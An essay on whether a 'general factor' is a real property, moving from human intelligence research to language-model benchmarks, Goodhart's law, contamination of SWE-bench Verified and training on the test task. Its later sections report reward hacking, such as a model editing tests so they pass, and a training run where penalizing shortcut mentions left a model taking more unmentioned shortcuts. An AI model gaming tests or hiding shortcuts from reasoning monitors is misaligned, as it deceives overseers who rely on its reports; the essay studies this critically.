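The best-known dispute about reification concerns human intelligence. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. According to Marsman and Rhemtulla's (2022) introduction to *Network Psychometrics in Action*, he then proposed that a stable trait, general intelligence or g, causes all the scores. Spearman thought of it as a kind of mental energy.

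In *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould called this reification. He objected that things can have a common factor without having a common cause. In his example, his own age, the population of Mexico, the price of Swiss cheese, the weight of his pet turtle and the average distance between galaxies all rose over the same ten years, so a single component would account for most of the variation in the yearly figures. Gould also pointed out that statisticians can describe the same test results with several separate factors and no general one, as the American psychologist Louis Thurstone had done.

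Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, distinguish psychometric g, an index of how strongly the tests correlate, from psychological g, something in the mind or brain that would make people better or worse at all of them. Hardly anyone disputes that psychometric g exists, but Gould objects to inferring psychological g from it. His objection shows that the inference needs more evidence, but not that psychological g doesn't exist, since a single cause would also produce these correlations. His list of rising figures is also a weak parallel, because time explains why they rise together, whereas Spearman's correlations hold between people who took the tests at the same age. Critics of g therefore needed to show how the correlations could arise without a single cause.

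### Overlapping elements

The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson had offered one explanation in 1916. Suppose that the mind contains 100 small elements, and that how well one of them works in a person has nothing to do with how well the others work. Each test draws on 50 elements picked at random, and a person's score is the sum of those 50. Any two tests will share about 25 elements. If every element varies equally from person to person, the correlation between two tests is

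shared elements ÷ √(elements in test 1 × elements in test 2),

which is 25 ÷ √(50 × 50), or 0.5. Human mental tests typically have an average correlation of 0.45 to 0.50. With ten of Thomson's tests, the first component would account for 55 per cent of the variation, and a psychologist might take it for mental energy. But this imaginary mind has no general ability, only 100 unrelated elements and tests that can't help overlapping.

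Van der Maas and colleagues summarise three objections to Thomson's theory raised by the psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck. First, some very narrow tests correlate closely with the general factor, although a narrow test should draw on few elements. Second, tests that seem unrelated can correlate strongly, while two that seem almost the same, repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards, correlate only modestly. Third, brain damage sometimes destroys one specific ability, whereas damage to shared elements should affect many. In 2006, van der Maas and colleagues thought these facts were hard to explain with Thomson's theory. In *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (2017), van der Maas, Kan and colleagues were less sure that the facts were solid. They added that some sharing of elements seems inevitable because nobody has managed to build a test of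 exactly one thing.

### Abilities that help each other grow

The second explanation comes from ecology. Van der Maas and colleagues imagine a biologist who surveys several small lakes and finds that those with cleaner water also have more fish and more kinds of plants. A general factor of lake quality would appear in the data, but the biologist wouldn't look for a substance that good lakes have more of. The measures rise together because clean water helps plants, plants shelter fish, and effects like these build up over time.

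They propose that mental abilities develop in a similar way, which they call mutualism. A larger vocabulary makes it easier to follow an argument, for instance, and following arguments teaches new words. In their model, ability i grows at the rate

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + (aᵢxᵢ/Kᵢ) Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ,

where xᵢ is the current level of the ability, aᵢ sets how fast it grows, Kᵢ is the level it would reach on its own, and Mᵢⱼ is how much another ability j helps it. The sum runs over all the other abilities. Growth stops when

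xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ,

so each ability ends up at its own limit plus whatever help it gets from the rest.

Suppose reasoning and vocabulary each help the other with a strength of 0.25. Dev's limits are 10 for reasoning and 6 for vocabulary, and Mia's are 10 for both. Solving the equations gives final reasoning levels of 12.3 for Dev and 13.3 for Mia. Mia reasons better, despite having the same reasoning limit, because her vocabulary helped her more. If the two limits are unrelated across the population and vary equally, the final levels will still have a correlation of 0.47, even though nothing in the model corresponds to g.

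Van der Maas and colleagues report that if all the abilities help each other equally, mutualism predicts exactly the same pattern of correlations as a single common cause that affects every test equally. In that case, researchers couldn't tell which account is right from adults' test scores, however many they had or however accurate the scores were.

Following people as they develop can help test mutualism, which predicts that being better at one ability speeds up later growth in another. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* tested this with 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart. Those who started with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and those who started with better reasoning gained more vocabulary. A mutualism model fitted these changes better than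 a model based on g. However, the study covers only two abilities, and good schooling might have produced some of the same pattern.

The psychologist Gilles Gignac has criticized mutualism too. He argued that if abilities become correlated by strengthening each other, the correlations should be weak in small children, but that g seems to be stable from the age of three. Van der Maas and Kan replied that his main premise was wrong. All three accounts could be partly true.

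### What can be said for g

Defenders of a general factor have more evidence than Spearman's correlations, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) summarizes it. Researchers have found the correlations in many populations and with many sets of tests. When they extracted g from sets of tests built independently by different people, the resulting g factors correlated above 0.95, so g doesn't depend much on who chose the tests. g also strongly predicts how well people do at work, how far they go in education and how healthy they are.

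The predictions are good evidence that g is useful, but weaker evidence that it is one thing. A credit score predicts who will repay a loan by combining past payments, debts and other things that affect repayment, and nobody thinks it measures a single quantity inside the borrower. Likewise, if reasoning, memory and vocabulary each help people at work, an index of all three will predict success at work whether or not they share a cause. The agreement between sets of tests has a similar explanation. In Thomson's imaginary mind, two long sets of tests would each cover nearly all the elements, so their totals would agree closely.

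A psychologist could answer all this by saying what g is. Candidates include processing speed, working memory capacity and brain size, and van der Maas and colleagues accept that these matter a great deal to intelligence. But after a century of research, none has won general acceptance as the single cause. An employer can use test scores to predict performance without settling the question, but someone who says that a pupil failed algebra *because* of low general intelligence has to answer it, since an index of test results doesn't explain the results that went into it.

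### A general factor in language models

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, looked for the same pattern in AI. They took 3,862 models from a public leaderboard, removed near-copies until 591 remained, and compared the remaining models' scores on 12 tests. Every pair of tests was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.73. A general factor accounted for about 66 per cent of the variation, compared with the usual 40 to 50 per cent in people.

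They had also expected to find four narrower abilities, based on a theory of human intelligence, but the data supported only one, a mixture of reading and specialist knowledge. They called the general factor "artificial general ability" and left open whether it reflects intelligence or only achievement, meaning how much a model has learned. The tests were similar, with nine of the twelve drawn from the exam questions in MMLU, and none tested spatial skills. Some of the 66 per cent may therefore come from the choice of tests.

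*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found an even larger factor, accounting for 75 per cent of the variation across 10 benchmarks and 156 models, and concluded that many benchmarks measure the same underlying construct. The correlations don't establish that, because measures of different skills can be correlated when they share a cause. A rich football club can afford better goalkeepers, defenders and strikers, so ratings of all three will be correlated across clubs, but a goalkeeper's rating still doesn't measure how well a striker scores goals.

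Two things might make language models' scores rise together, as money does in the earlier example. One is time, as in Gould's list. Developers' methods improve every year, so newer models tend to beat older ones at everything. Krakauer tested this with 19 models scored on the same five benchmarks. The first component accounted for 90 per cent of the variation. After he subtracted the score that each model's release date would predict, the figure was 77 per cent, and all ten correlations between benchmarks were still positive. Steady improvement over time therefore explains part of the factor but not most of it, at least in this small sample.

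The other is size, measured by a model's number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between size and their general factor, and most of the gain came below about 10 billion parameters. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns argues that the general factor is mainly a stand-in for size. The analysis covers 4,395 models and 19 reasoning tasks, from counting objects to spotting sarcasm. In an ordinary factor analysis, one dominant factor accounted for 72 per cent of the variation explained by all the factors together. Size alone accounted for about 47 per cent of the differences between models on that factor.

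Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, assumes that each capability depends partly on the logarithm of a model's size and partly on other things, and that the capabilities then determine the test scores, with some error. It also converts the scores so that they follow an S-shaped curve as capability rises, since a score can't go below guessing or above 100 per cent. This version no longer has a dominant factor, and the three largest factors account for 41, 36 and 14 per cent. Kearns interprets them, roughly, as simple counting and parsing, common-sense reasoning, and keeping track of many steps. Kearns concludes that the general factor was an illusion that disappears once the analysis takes size into account.

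The thesis's results don't quite support this. Kearns also fitted a version with the converted scores but without size, and its three largest factors accounted for 41, 37 and 14 per cent, almost the same split as with size. So converting the scores broke up the dominant factor, and adding size made little difference. The new factors can also correlate with one another, and all three rise with size, so a general ability could still be present in what they share. Spearman and Thurstone had the same dispute, with Spearman finding a general factor where Thurstone found a set of related abilities.

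Other figures in the thesis suggest that size is an important part of the story but not all of it. Subtracting the effect of size from every score reduced the average correlation between tasks only from 0.64 to 0.48. When Kearns predicted the results on each task from the other 18, the structured model had a smaller error than a prediction from size alone on all 19 tasks. The models' scores therefore share something that their number of parameters doesn't capture. This may be a general ability, or just the amount and quality of the text that each model learned from. (The structured model also had a lower average error than a rival method based on principal components, but that difference was not statistically significant.)

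### Evidence for one real property

If researchers can't use correlations to distinguish a single ability from several, they have to change something and see what else changes. The three explanations make different predictions. If one ability underlies every test, improving it should raise scores on all of them, including tests written later, and the tests most closely tied to the factor should gain the most. If tests overlap as Thomson thought, improving one element, such as the ability to read long questions accurately, should help on the tests that use it but not on the others. If abilities help each other grow, practice in one should gradually improve related abilities.

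AI researchers can run this experiment more easily than psychologists, who can't make copies of a child. A developer could copy a half-trained model, give one copy extra geometry training, then train both the same way and compare them on law, coding and chess. A gain that stayed within geometry would count against mutualism. It wouldn't rule out a general ability, because the extra training might have taught only geometry. So the developer would also have to find a change that improves everything and work out how.

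A factor should also appear among models of the same size and age trained on similar amounts of text, and the models should rank in nearly the same order on another team's tests. On Borsboom's account of validity, researchers would still have to show that differences in the ability cause the differences in scores. No study of language models has come close to meeting all these requirements. But someone who uses the score only as a compass, in Koyejo's sense, doesn't need to establish what causes it.

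Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose measuring generality instead of searching for an underlying trait. They call the belief that benchmark success reflects one such trait "realism". If Q describes how often each kind of task comes up, and f(t) is how well a model does on task t, the model's generality is the average of f(t) weighted by Q. This avoids reification because the score describes only how well the model does and over what range of tasks. The score also depends openly on the choice of tasks. A hospital and a games studio have different tasks, so they would have different Qs and might rank the same models in opposite orders. Anyone using the measure has to say which tasks they mean, which people can avoid when they talk about general intelligence, but Dhar and colleagues have no formula for choosing the tasks.

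### Whether people make the substitution

Some AI researchers have written about benchmarks as if they were the abilities they sample. Raji and colleagues give the example of ImageNet, a collection of photographs. Its creators presented it as the most comprehensive coverage of the visual world, one of them later called it an attempt to map "the entire world of objects", and others cited rising scores as progress towards general-purpose AI. Raji and colleagues compare this to a *Sesame Street* book in which Grover visits a museum that supposedly holds everything in the whole wide world. The museum has a room for carrots and a room for things you find on a wall, but the door marked "Everything Else" leads outside.

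A poll of 1,000 people can tell us a lot about a country of 60 million because pollsters know which population they are sampling. Raji and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that no fixed set of data can measure a general ability, on the grounds that any set is finite and specific. But the builders of general benchmarks such as GLUE usually don't know which population of tasks they are sampling. Raji and colleagues point out that most have used whatever tasks were available, so nobody can justify including those tasks and leaving out similar ones.

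People who work with benchmarks are often more careful about scores than those who write the publicity. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *More than Marketing?*, interviewed 19 people in the United States who had used benchmarks in their work or decided against it. All of them used scores to compare models, but they differed over what a higher score meant. Those in research generally considered a model better if it beat the benchmark. One said that "the goal in academia is to just push the number higher", and another said that a paper that didn't beat the benchmark wouldn't get published.

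Interviewees in product development and policy mostly wanted more than a benchmark score. A low score could stop a project, but a high one wasn't enough to get a model released, and one engineer had never seen anyone make a critical decision because of a benchmark. A researcher working on medical AI had found that multiple-choice results poorly predicted how models performed in a clinic. Another interviewee compared a benchmark score to body weight, which is useful for tracking one person from week to week but doesn't show which of two people is healthier.

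The difference makes sense, since a product team soon hears from its customers if a high-scoring model works badly, while a researcher may never see anyone use the model. But the academics may not have been confused, because someone can chase a higher number that journals reward while knowing that it isn't the same as understanding language. Interviews also depend on what people notice about themselves, and the lifeguard manager, if asked, would probably have said that he cared about safety.

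Experiments can get around this by looking at what people decide. The accounting researchers Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and William Tayler ran such experiments in business settings and named the substitution surrogation. It happens when managers lose sight of a goal and act as though its measure were the goal. For example, a company that wants loyal customers might track them with a satisfaction survey. A manager who surrogates will prefer a plan that raises the survey score to one that would keep more customers. This differs from knowingly chasing a bonus, because the manager believes the plan serves the company's aim.

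In *Lost in Translation* (2012), participants acted as managers, and the researchers varied how their pay depended on measures of a strategic goal. Paying them according to a single measure increased surrogation, while paying them according to several measures of the same goal reduced it, probably because measures that sometimes conflict remind people that none of them is the goal. In a second paper (2013), Choi, Hecht and Tayler found that people who had helped choose the strategy were less prone to surrogation than people who were given it.

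These were role-plays. A manager with years of experience with real customers might be better at resisting the habit of taking the score for the property, or might have had years to form it. The result about several measures is encouraging for anyone who publishes separate sub-scores. It is less so for a composite index, because paying people on the average of several measures gives them a single number again.

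## What happens when the score becomes a target

A score can also become a worse guide because people start aiming at it. For example, would-be lifeguards who are tested on their sprint may give up rescue practice to work on it.

The economist Charles Goodhart described this problem in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, remarking that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once officials put pressure on it for control purposes. Most people now quote Goodhart's law in the words of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

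The American psychologist Donald Campbell also worried about damage to the thing being measured. Campbell's law holds that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". For example, he argued that school test scores can be a good guide to achievement under normal teaching, but when teachers aim to raise them, they become a worse guide and the teaching suffers. In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim (2020) credits Campbell with noticing the problem first.

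*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms that can break the link between a goal and its proxy. Regressional and extremal effects can arise just from choosing among existing systems by their scores. Causal effects arise when someone acts to change a score, and adversarial effects arise when people with their own aims respond to it. The four often occur together.

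### Picking the best of 100

Regressional Goodhart happens because a high score usually reflects some luck or irrelevant advantage as well as the property being measured. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. Tall people tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest applicant is unlikely to be the best player.

Suppose 100 AI systems take a wisdom test, and each system's score S is its wisdom P plus independent noise N:

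S = P + N.

P and N are both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Because they vary equally, each accounts on average for half of any score, so a system that scores s has an expected wisdom of s/2.

The scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 2.5 × 1.41 = 3.5. But we should expect it to have only about 1.8 of the property. The wisest of the 100 has about 2.5, and is usually a different system. The winner's score is too high because we picked the system for its high score, even though nobody cheated and the noise averages zero across all the systems.

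*Embedded Agency* suggests that this is the easiest kind of Goodhart effect to beat, because we can apply Bayes' rule, which here means halving every score. Halving doesn't change the order, so the top scorer is still the best bet. But to apply the rule we have to know how noisy the test is, and that is hard to find out for wisdom because there is no agreed outcome to check the scores against.

A poorly chosen test makes the problem worse. Suppose two tests reflect wisdom equally well, and their scores correlate only because both reflect it. If the correlation is 0.30, about the highest between real wisdom tests, wisdom accounts for 30 per cent of the variance in each score and noise for the other 70 per cent. If wisdom still has a standard deviation of 1, the top scorer among 100 systems scores about 4.6, which is higher than before, but its expected wisdom is only about 1.4, so it is probably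 less wise than the earlier winner.

When a property is vague, much of this noise will come from something other than luck, such as a stable habit of writing "I might be wrong" that the test happens to reward. If the extra points in the first example came from luck, the winner's expected score on a second version of the test would be about 1.8, and the testers would notice the drop. But a winner who got those points through a habit of phrasing would score about 3.5 again, which the testers might take as confirmation.

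Assuming a normal distribution is also fairly optimistic, because it makes enormous errors very rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if large errors are common enough compared with large differences in the property, the highest scores can be negatively correlated with the property. For example, a pupil whose mark rises from 60 to 75 has probably studied, but one who suddenly gets 100 on a very hard exam may well have seen the answers, so past a certain point a higher mark is a reason to expect less knowledge.

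### When the relationship changes

In extremal Goodhart, the score and the property are correlated over the usual range but not beyond it. Suppose the benefit of refusing a share x of doubtful requests is x − x². The benefit peaks when a system refuses 50 per cent of them and falls to zero when it refuses them all. But existing systems refuse between 10 and 20 per cent, and over that range the benefit rises from 0.09 to 0.16. A benchmark designer who looked only at those systems might conclude that more refusal is always better.

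Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish this kind of oversimplified relationship from a change of regime, in which the relationship itself differs at the extremes. One of their examples is a wind gauge that reads too low when the wind exceeds the speed it was built for. Similarly, METR's tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

Causal Goodhart arises when someone changes the score without changing whatever linked it to the property. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses the length of answers as an example. Before a model is trained to write at length, its longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers need more words. After that training, it may pad its answers without adding information, which makes them longer but no better.

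Adversarial Goodhart involves someone whose aims differ from those of the person who set the target. In a story from colonial India, which may not be true, the British offered a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect it. Similarly, a regulator might license whichever AI models score highest on a safety test. A company with two equally safe models could use the test for its own aim by preparing only the more profitable one, which would then be likely to get the licence.

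A model can itself exploit a score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* described the models of 2022 as too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, but warned that later models might.

### Google's accidental penalty

During reinforcement learning, a model may find a way to earn the reward without doing the task properly. Researchers call this reward hacking. For example, a model asked to fix a program might change the tests so they always pass. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives developers a chance to spot such shortcuts.

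Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with hacking appeared 61 per cent less often, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent over the same period. If the number of shortcuts rose in line with those signs, 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silent, would have become 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. Someone who judged the model by its vocabulary would have reported a large improvement while silent shortcuts roughly quadrupled.

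Penalizing the model for mentioning shortcuts produced a causal Goodhart effect. The mentions were useful evidence because the model tended to mention the shortcuts it took. The penalty discouraged the mentions directly, and the model could avoid it by not mentioning its shortcuts.

In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the 61 per cent fall. The comparison doesn't show that the penalty also caused the 26 per cent rise, since a model may learn more shortcuts during training anyway. This was also a small run, not part of any production model. Still, it is a warning to anyone who wants to score a model's honesty or wisdom from its reasoning and then train on the score.

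### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified became one of the standard tests of AI programming. It has 500 tasks based on problems reported in 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets a description of the problem and the code from before the repair, and must fix the problem. It succeeds if its new code passes tests the model can't see. OpenAI published the benchmark in August 2024, after engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks from an earlier version and removed those they found faulty.

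In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and urged other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. Many of the remaining tests reject correct solutions, and the leading models had seen some of the answers in training.

Engineers looked for bad tests in 138 tasks that o3, an older OpenAI model, had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of the tasks. Some tests required details that the description never mentioned. One called a function named "get_annotation", so a correct repair that used any other name would fail. Other tests checked for features that nobody had asked for.

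The 59.4 per cent applies only to tasks that were hard for o3. That is about 82 faulty tasks, or 16 per cent of the full 500. If those were impossible to pass without inside knowledge, a perfect programmer would score about 84 per cent. The best published score was already 80.9 per cent.

OpenAI also found signs of such inside knowledge. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required an option that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning gave the approximate software version that had introduced it. OpenAI then used another model to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks. All three reproduced details of some original repairs or task descriptions. Gemini 3 Flash recited one repair after receiving only the task's identification number.

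The two faults made each other worse. A test that rejects good work for missing an unstated requirement is equally unfair to every model if none of them knows the requirement. Once some models have seen the answer, the tasks with such tests give them the largest advantage.

This needn't involve cheating, because developers routinely train on open-source code. It is also hard to prevent. *BAITBENCH* (2026) notes that a search for exact matches misses paraphrased test questions, and that information can leak without copying if developers keep testing on the same questions. A developer who tries 100 versions of a model and publishes the best score has repeated the best-of-100 calculation with its own models.

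OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the new benchmark's tasks are broken too. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 per cent to 80.3 per cent in eight months. Sound tasks could account for only about 70 points of that top score, so at least about 10 points came from broken ones. Some of the solutions to broken tasks may still have been good, because one common fault was a test that was too lenient, which a correct solution would also pass.

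OpenAI sells coding models, so it has an interest in which benchmarks people use. But it had helped create the benchmark it was criticising, and the research group Epoch AI now labels that benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

### Training on the test task

A model can gain an advantage without seeing any test questions if its developer trains it on similar ones. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) calls this "training on the test task" and treats it as acceptable, or at least unavoidable. But a comparison can mislead if some models have had much more of this training than others.

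They tested 56 models on MMLU's exam questions and GSM8K's school maths problems. To compare models trained before and after November 2023, they fitted the equation

A = α max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε.

A is a model's accuracy, C is the amount of computing used to train it, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average advantage over older ones trained with the same amount of computing. The constant c allows for models too small to do better than guessing, α is the gain from additional computing once models do better than guessing, and ε is random error.

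The newer models led the older ones by 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then trained every model further on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. This reduced the newer models' lead to half a point on each benchmark, a difference that could easily be chance.

They also tried to create the gap on purpose by giving extra practice to only some copies of the older models. Those copies led the others by about 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K. When both groups received further practice, the difference almost disappeared.

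A further experiment suggests that the newer models had become better at answering multiple-choice questions, and had not simply memorised MMLU. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, researchers usually check which of four possible answers a model rates as the most likely continuation of the question. The newer models had no clear advantage when tested this way. They did better than the older models when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues listed the four answers and asked the models to pick one, as MMLU does.

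The higher scores may still be useful despite these results. A model that has practised on hundreds of thousands of maths problems may really be better at school maths, which would matter to a tutor choosing a model. The scores are more misleading as evidence that one company has found a better way to build models. They are also weak evidence of a broad property such as understanding, because practice at picking from four options can raise an MMLU score without improving what most people would call understanding.

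With a narrow skill such as maths, we can usually tell whether practice has improved the skill or only the score, for instance by setting the problems in a different form. This is harder with wisdom. If a developer trains a model on thousands of family dilemmas and the model's ratings go up, the model may have become wiser or only learned what raters like. People who disagree about what wisdom is will also disagree about which problems would reveal the difference.

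### Value capture

A target can also change what people want. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls this value capture. A person with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually as a number, and the simplified version takes over the person's reasoning. Someone who buys a fitness tracker to become healthier might end up walking 10,000 steps a day on a sprained ankle.

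Nguyen also discusses American law schools. Applicants once had to find out how schools differed and decide what they wanted from a legal education. Now many just try to get into the school that places highest in a well-known ranking. This goes further than surrogation, in which a manager still means to serve the original goal but mistakes the measure for it. A captured applicant may no longer have any other idea of what makes a law school good.

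Similarly, an AI researcher might enter the field because she wants machines that understand people, and ten years later judge her career by her leaderboard rankings. Nguyen objects to this because institutions make their numbers simple and easy to compare so that they work for everyone, whereas a person's values should suit her own life, and she should be able to revise them as she learns more.

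Simple targets do help people. A runner who wants to get fit may be wise to aim for a faster five-kilometre time, provided she can drop the target when her knees start to hurt. Nguyen's account is also a philosophical argument, and doesn't show how common value capture is.

The risk is greater when a property has no agreed definition. If every laboratory adopted a benchmark that scored wisdom by humility and willingness to see other viewpoints, newcomers might learn to define wisdom that way. By that definition, a humble political fixer who enriches himself would count as wise. People might stop debating whether wisdom requires good aims, even though the question had not been settled.

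### Hardt's defence

Benchmarks have been surprisingly useful given all these faults. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who co-wrote the study of training on the test task, calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". It also describes how the ImageNet benchmark revived interest in neural networks in 2012, when one easily beat the other methods at classifying images.

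*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) acknowledges the usual criticisms, including Goodhart's law. An article of the same title from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, where Hardt is a director, defends benchmarks on the grounds that scores often change between datasets, even similar ones, but the order of the models tends to stay the same. The main scientific product of a benchmark is therefore its ranking.

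The replication of ImageNet supports this, because scores fell on the new pictures while the models' ranking hardly changed. For a more demanding test, researchers built ImageNot from noisy web material and made it as different from ImageNet as possible, except in size. They trained the main neural-network designs of the ImageNet years on it from scratch and got the same ranking.

The defence also fits the best-of-100 calculation, where the winner's score of 3.5 greatly exaggerates its wisdom but the winner is still the best choice on the evidence. As with Koyejo's compass, researchers who repeatedly pick the better of two methods can make progress even when every published score is too high.

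According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, it is less clear why rankings should remain reliable when researchers keep reusing the same benchmark. The ImageNot result also depended on every design learning from the same data, whereas companies train today's language models on different and mostly secret data. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that some families of models looked much better than others until all of them had the same practice, so unequal preparation can distort rankings as well as scores.

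Hardt's defence can apply to a vague property when different reasonable tests of it rank the models similarly, developers have prepared the models to a similar extent, and we only need to know which model is better. Comparing two training methods for language understanding might meet these conditions. Comparing a current model with one from 2019 might too, because the difference is so large that the choice of test hardly matters.

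The defence doesn't cover choosing the wiser of two closely ranked models, because their order depends too much on which measure we use. For safety, the order can even reverse, as it tended to between the refusal tests and OR-Bench-Hard. The defence also doesn't give a regulator Koyejo's certificate, because a model can be the safest of 100 and still be unsafe.

Even a stable ranking may be a ranking of something else, such as general capability in the case of ETHICS and TruthfulQA.

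Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recommend giving all models the same practice before comparing them. This is feasible for school maths, where people largely agree on what to practise. For wisdom, someone would have to choose the dilemmas and decide which answers the models should learn from, so disagreement about what wisdom is would affect the practice as well as the test.
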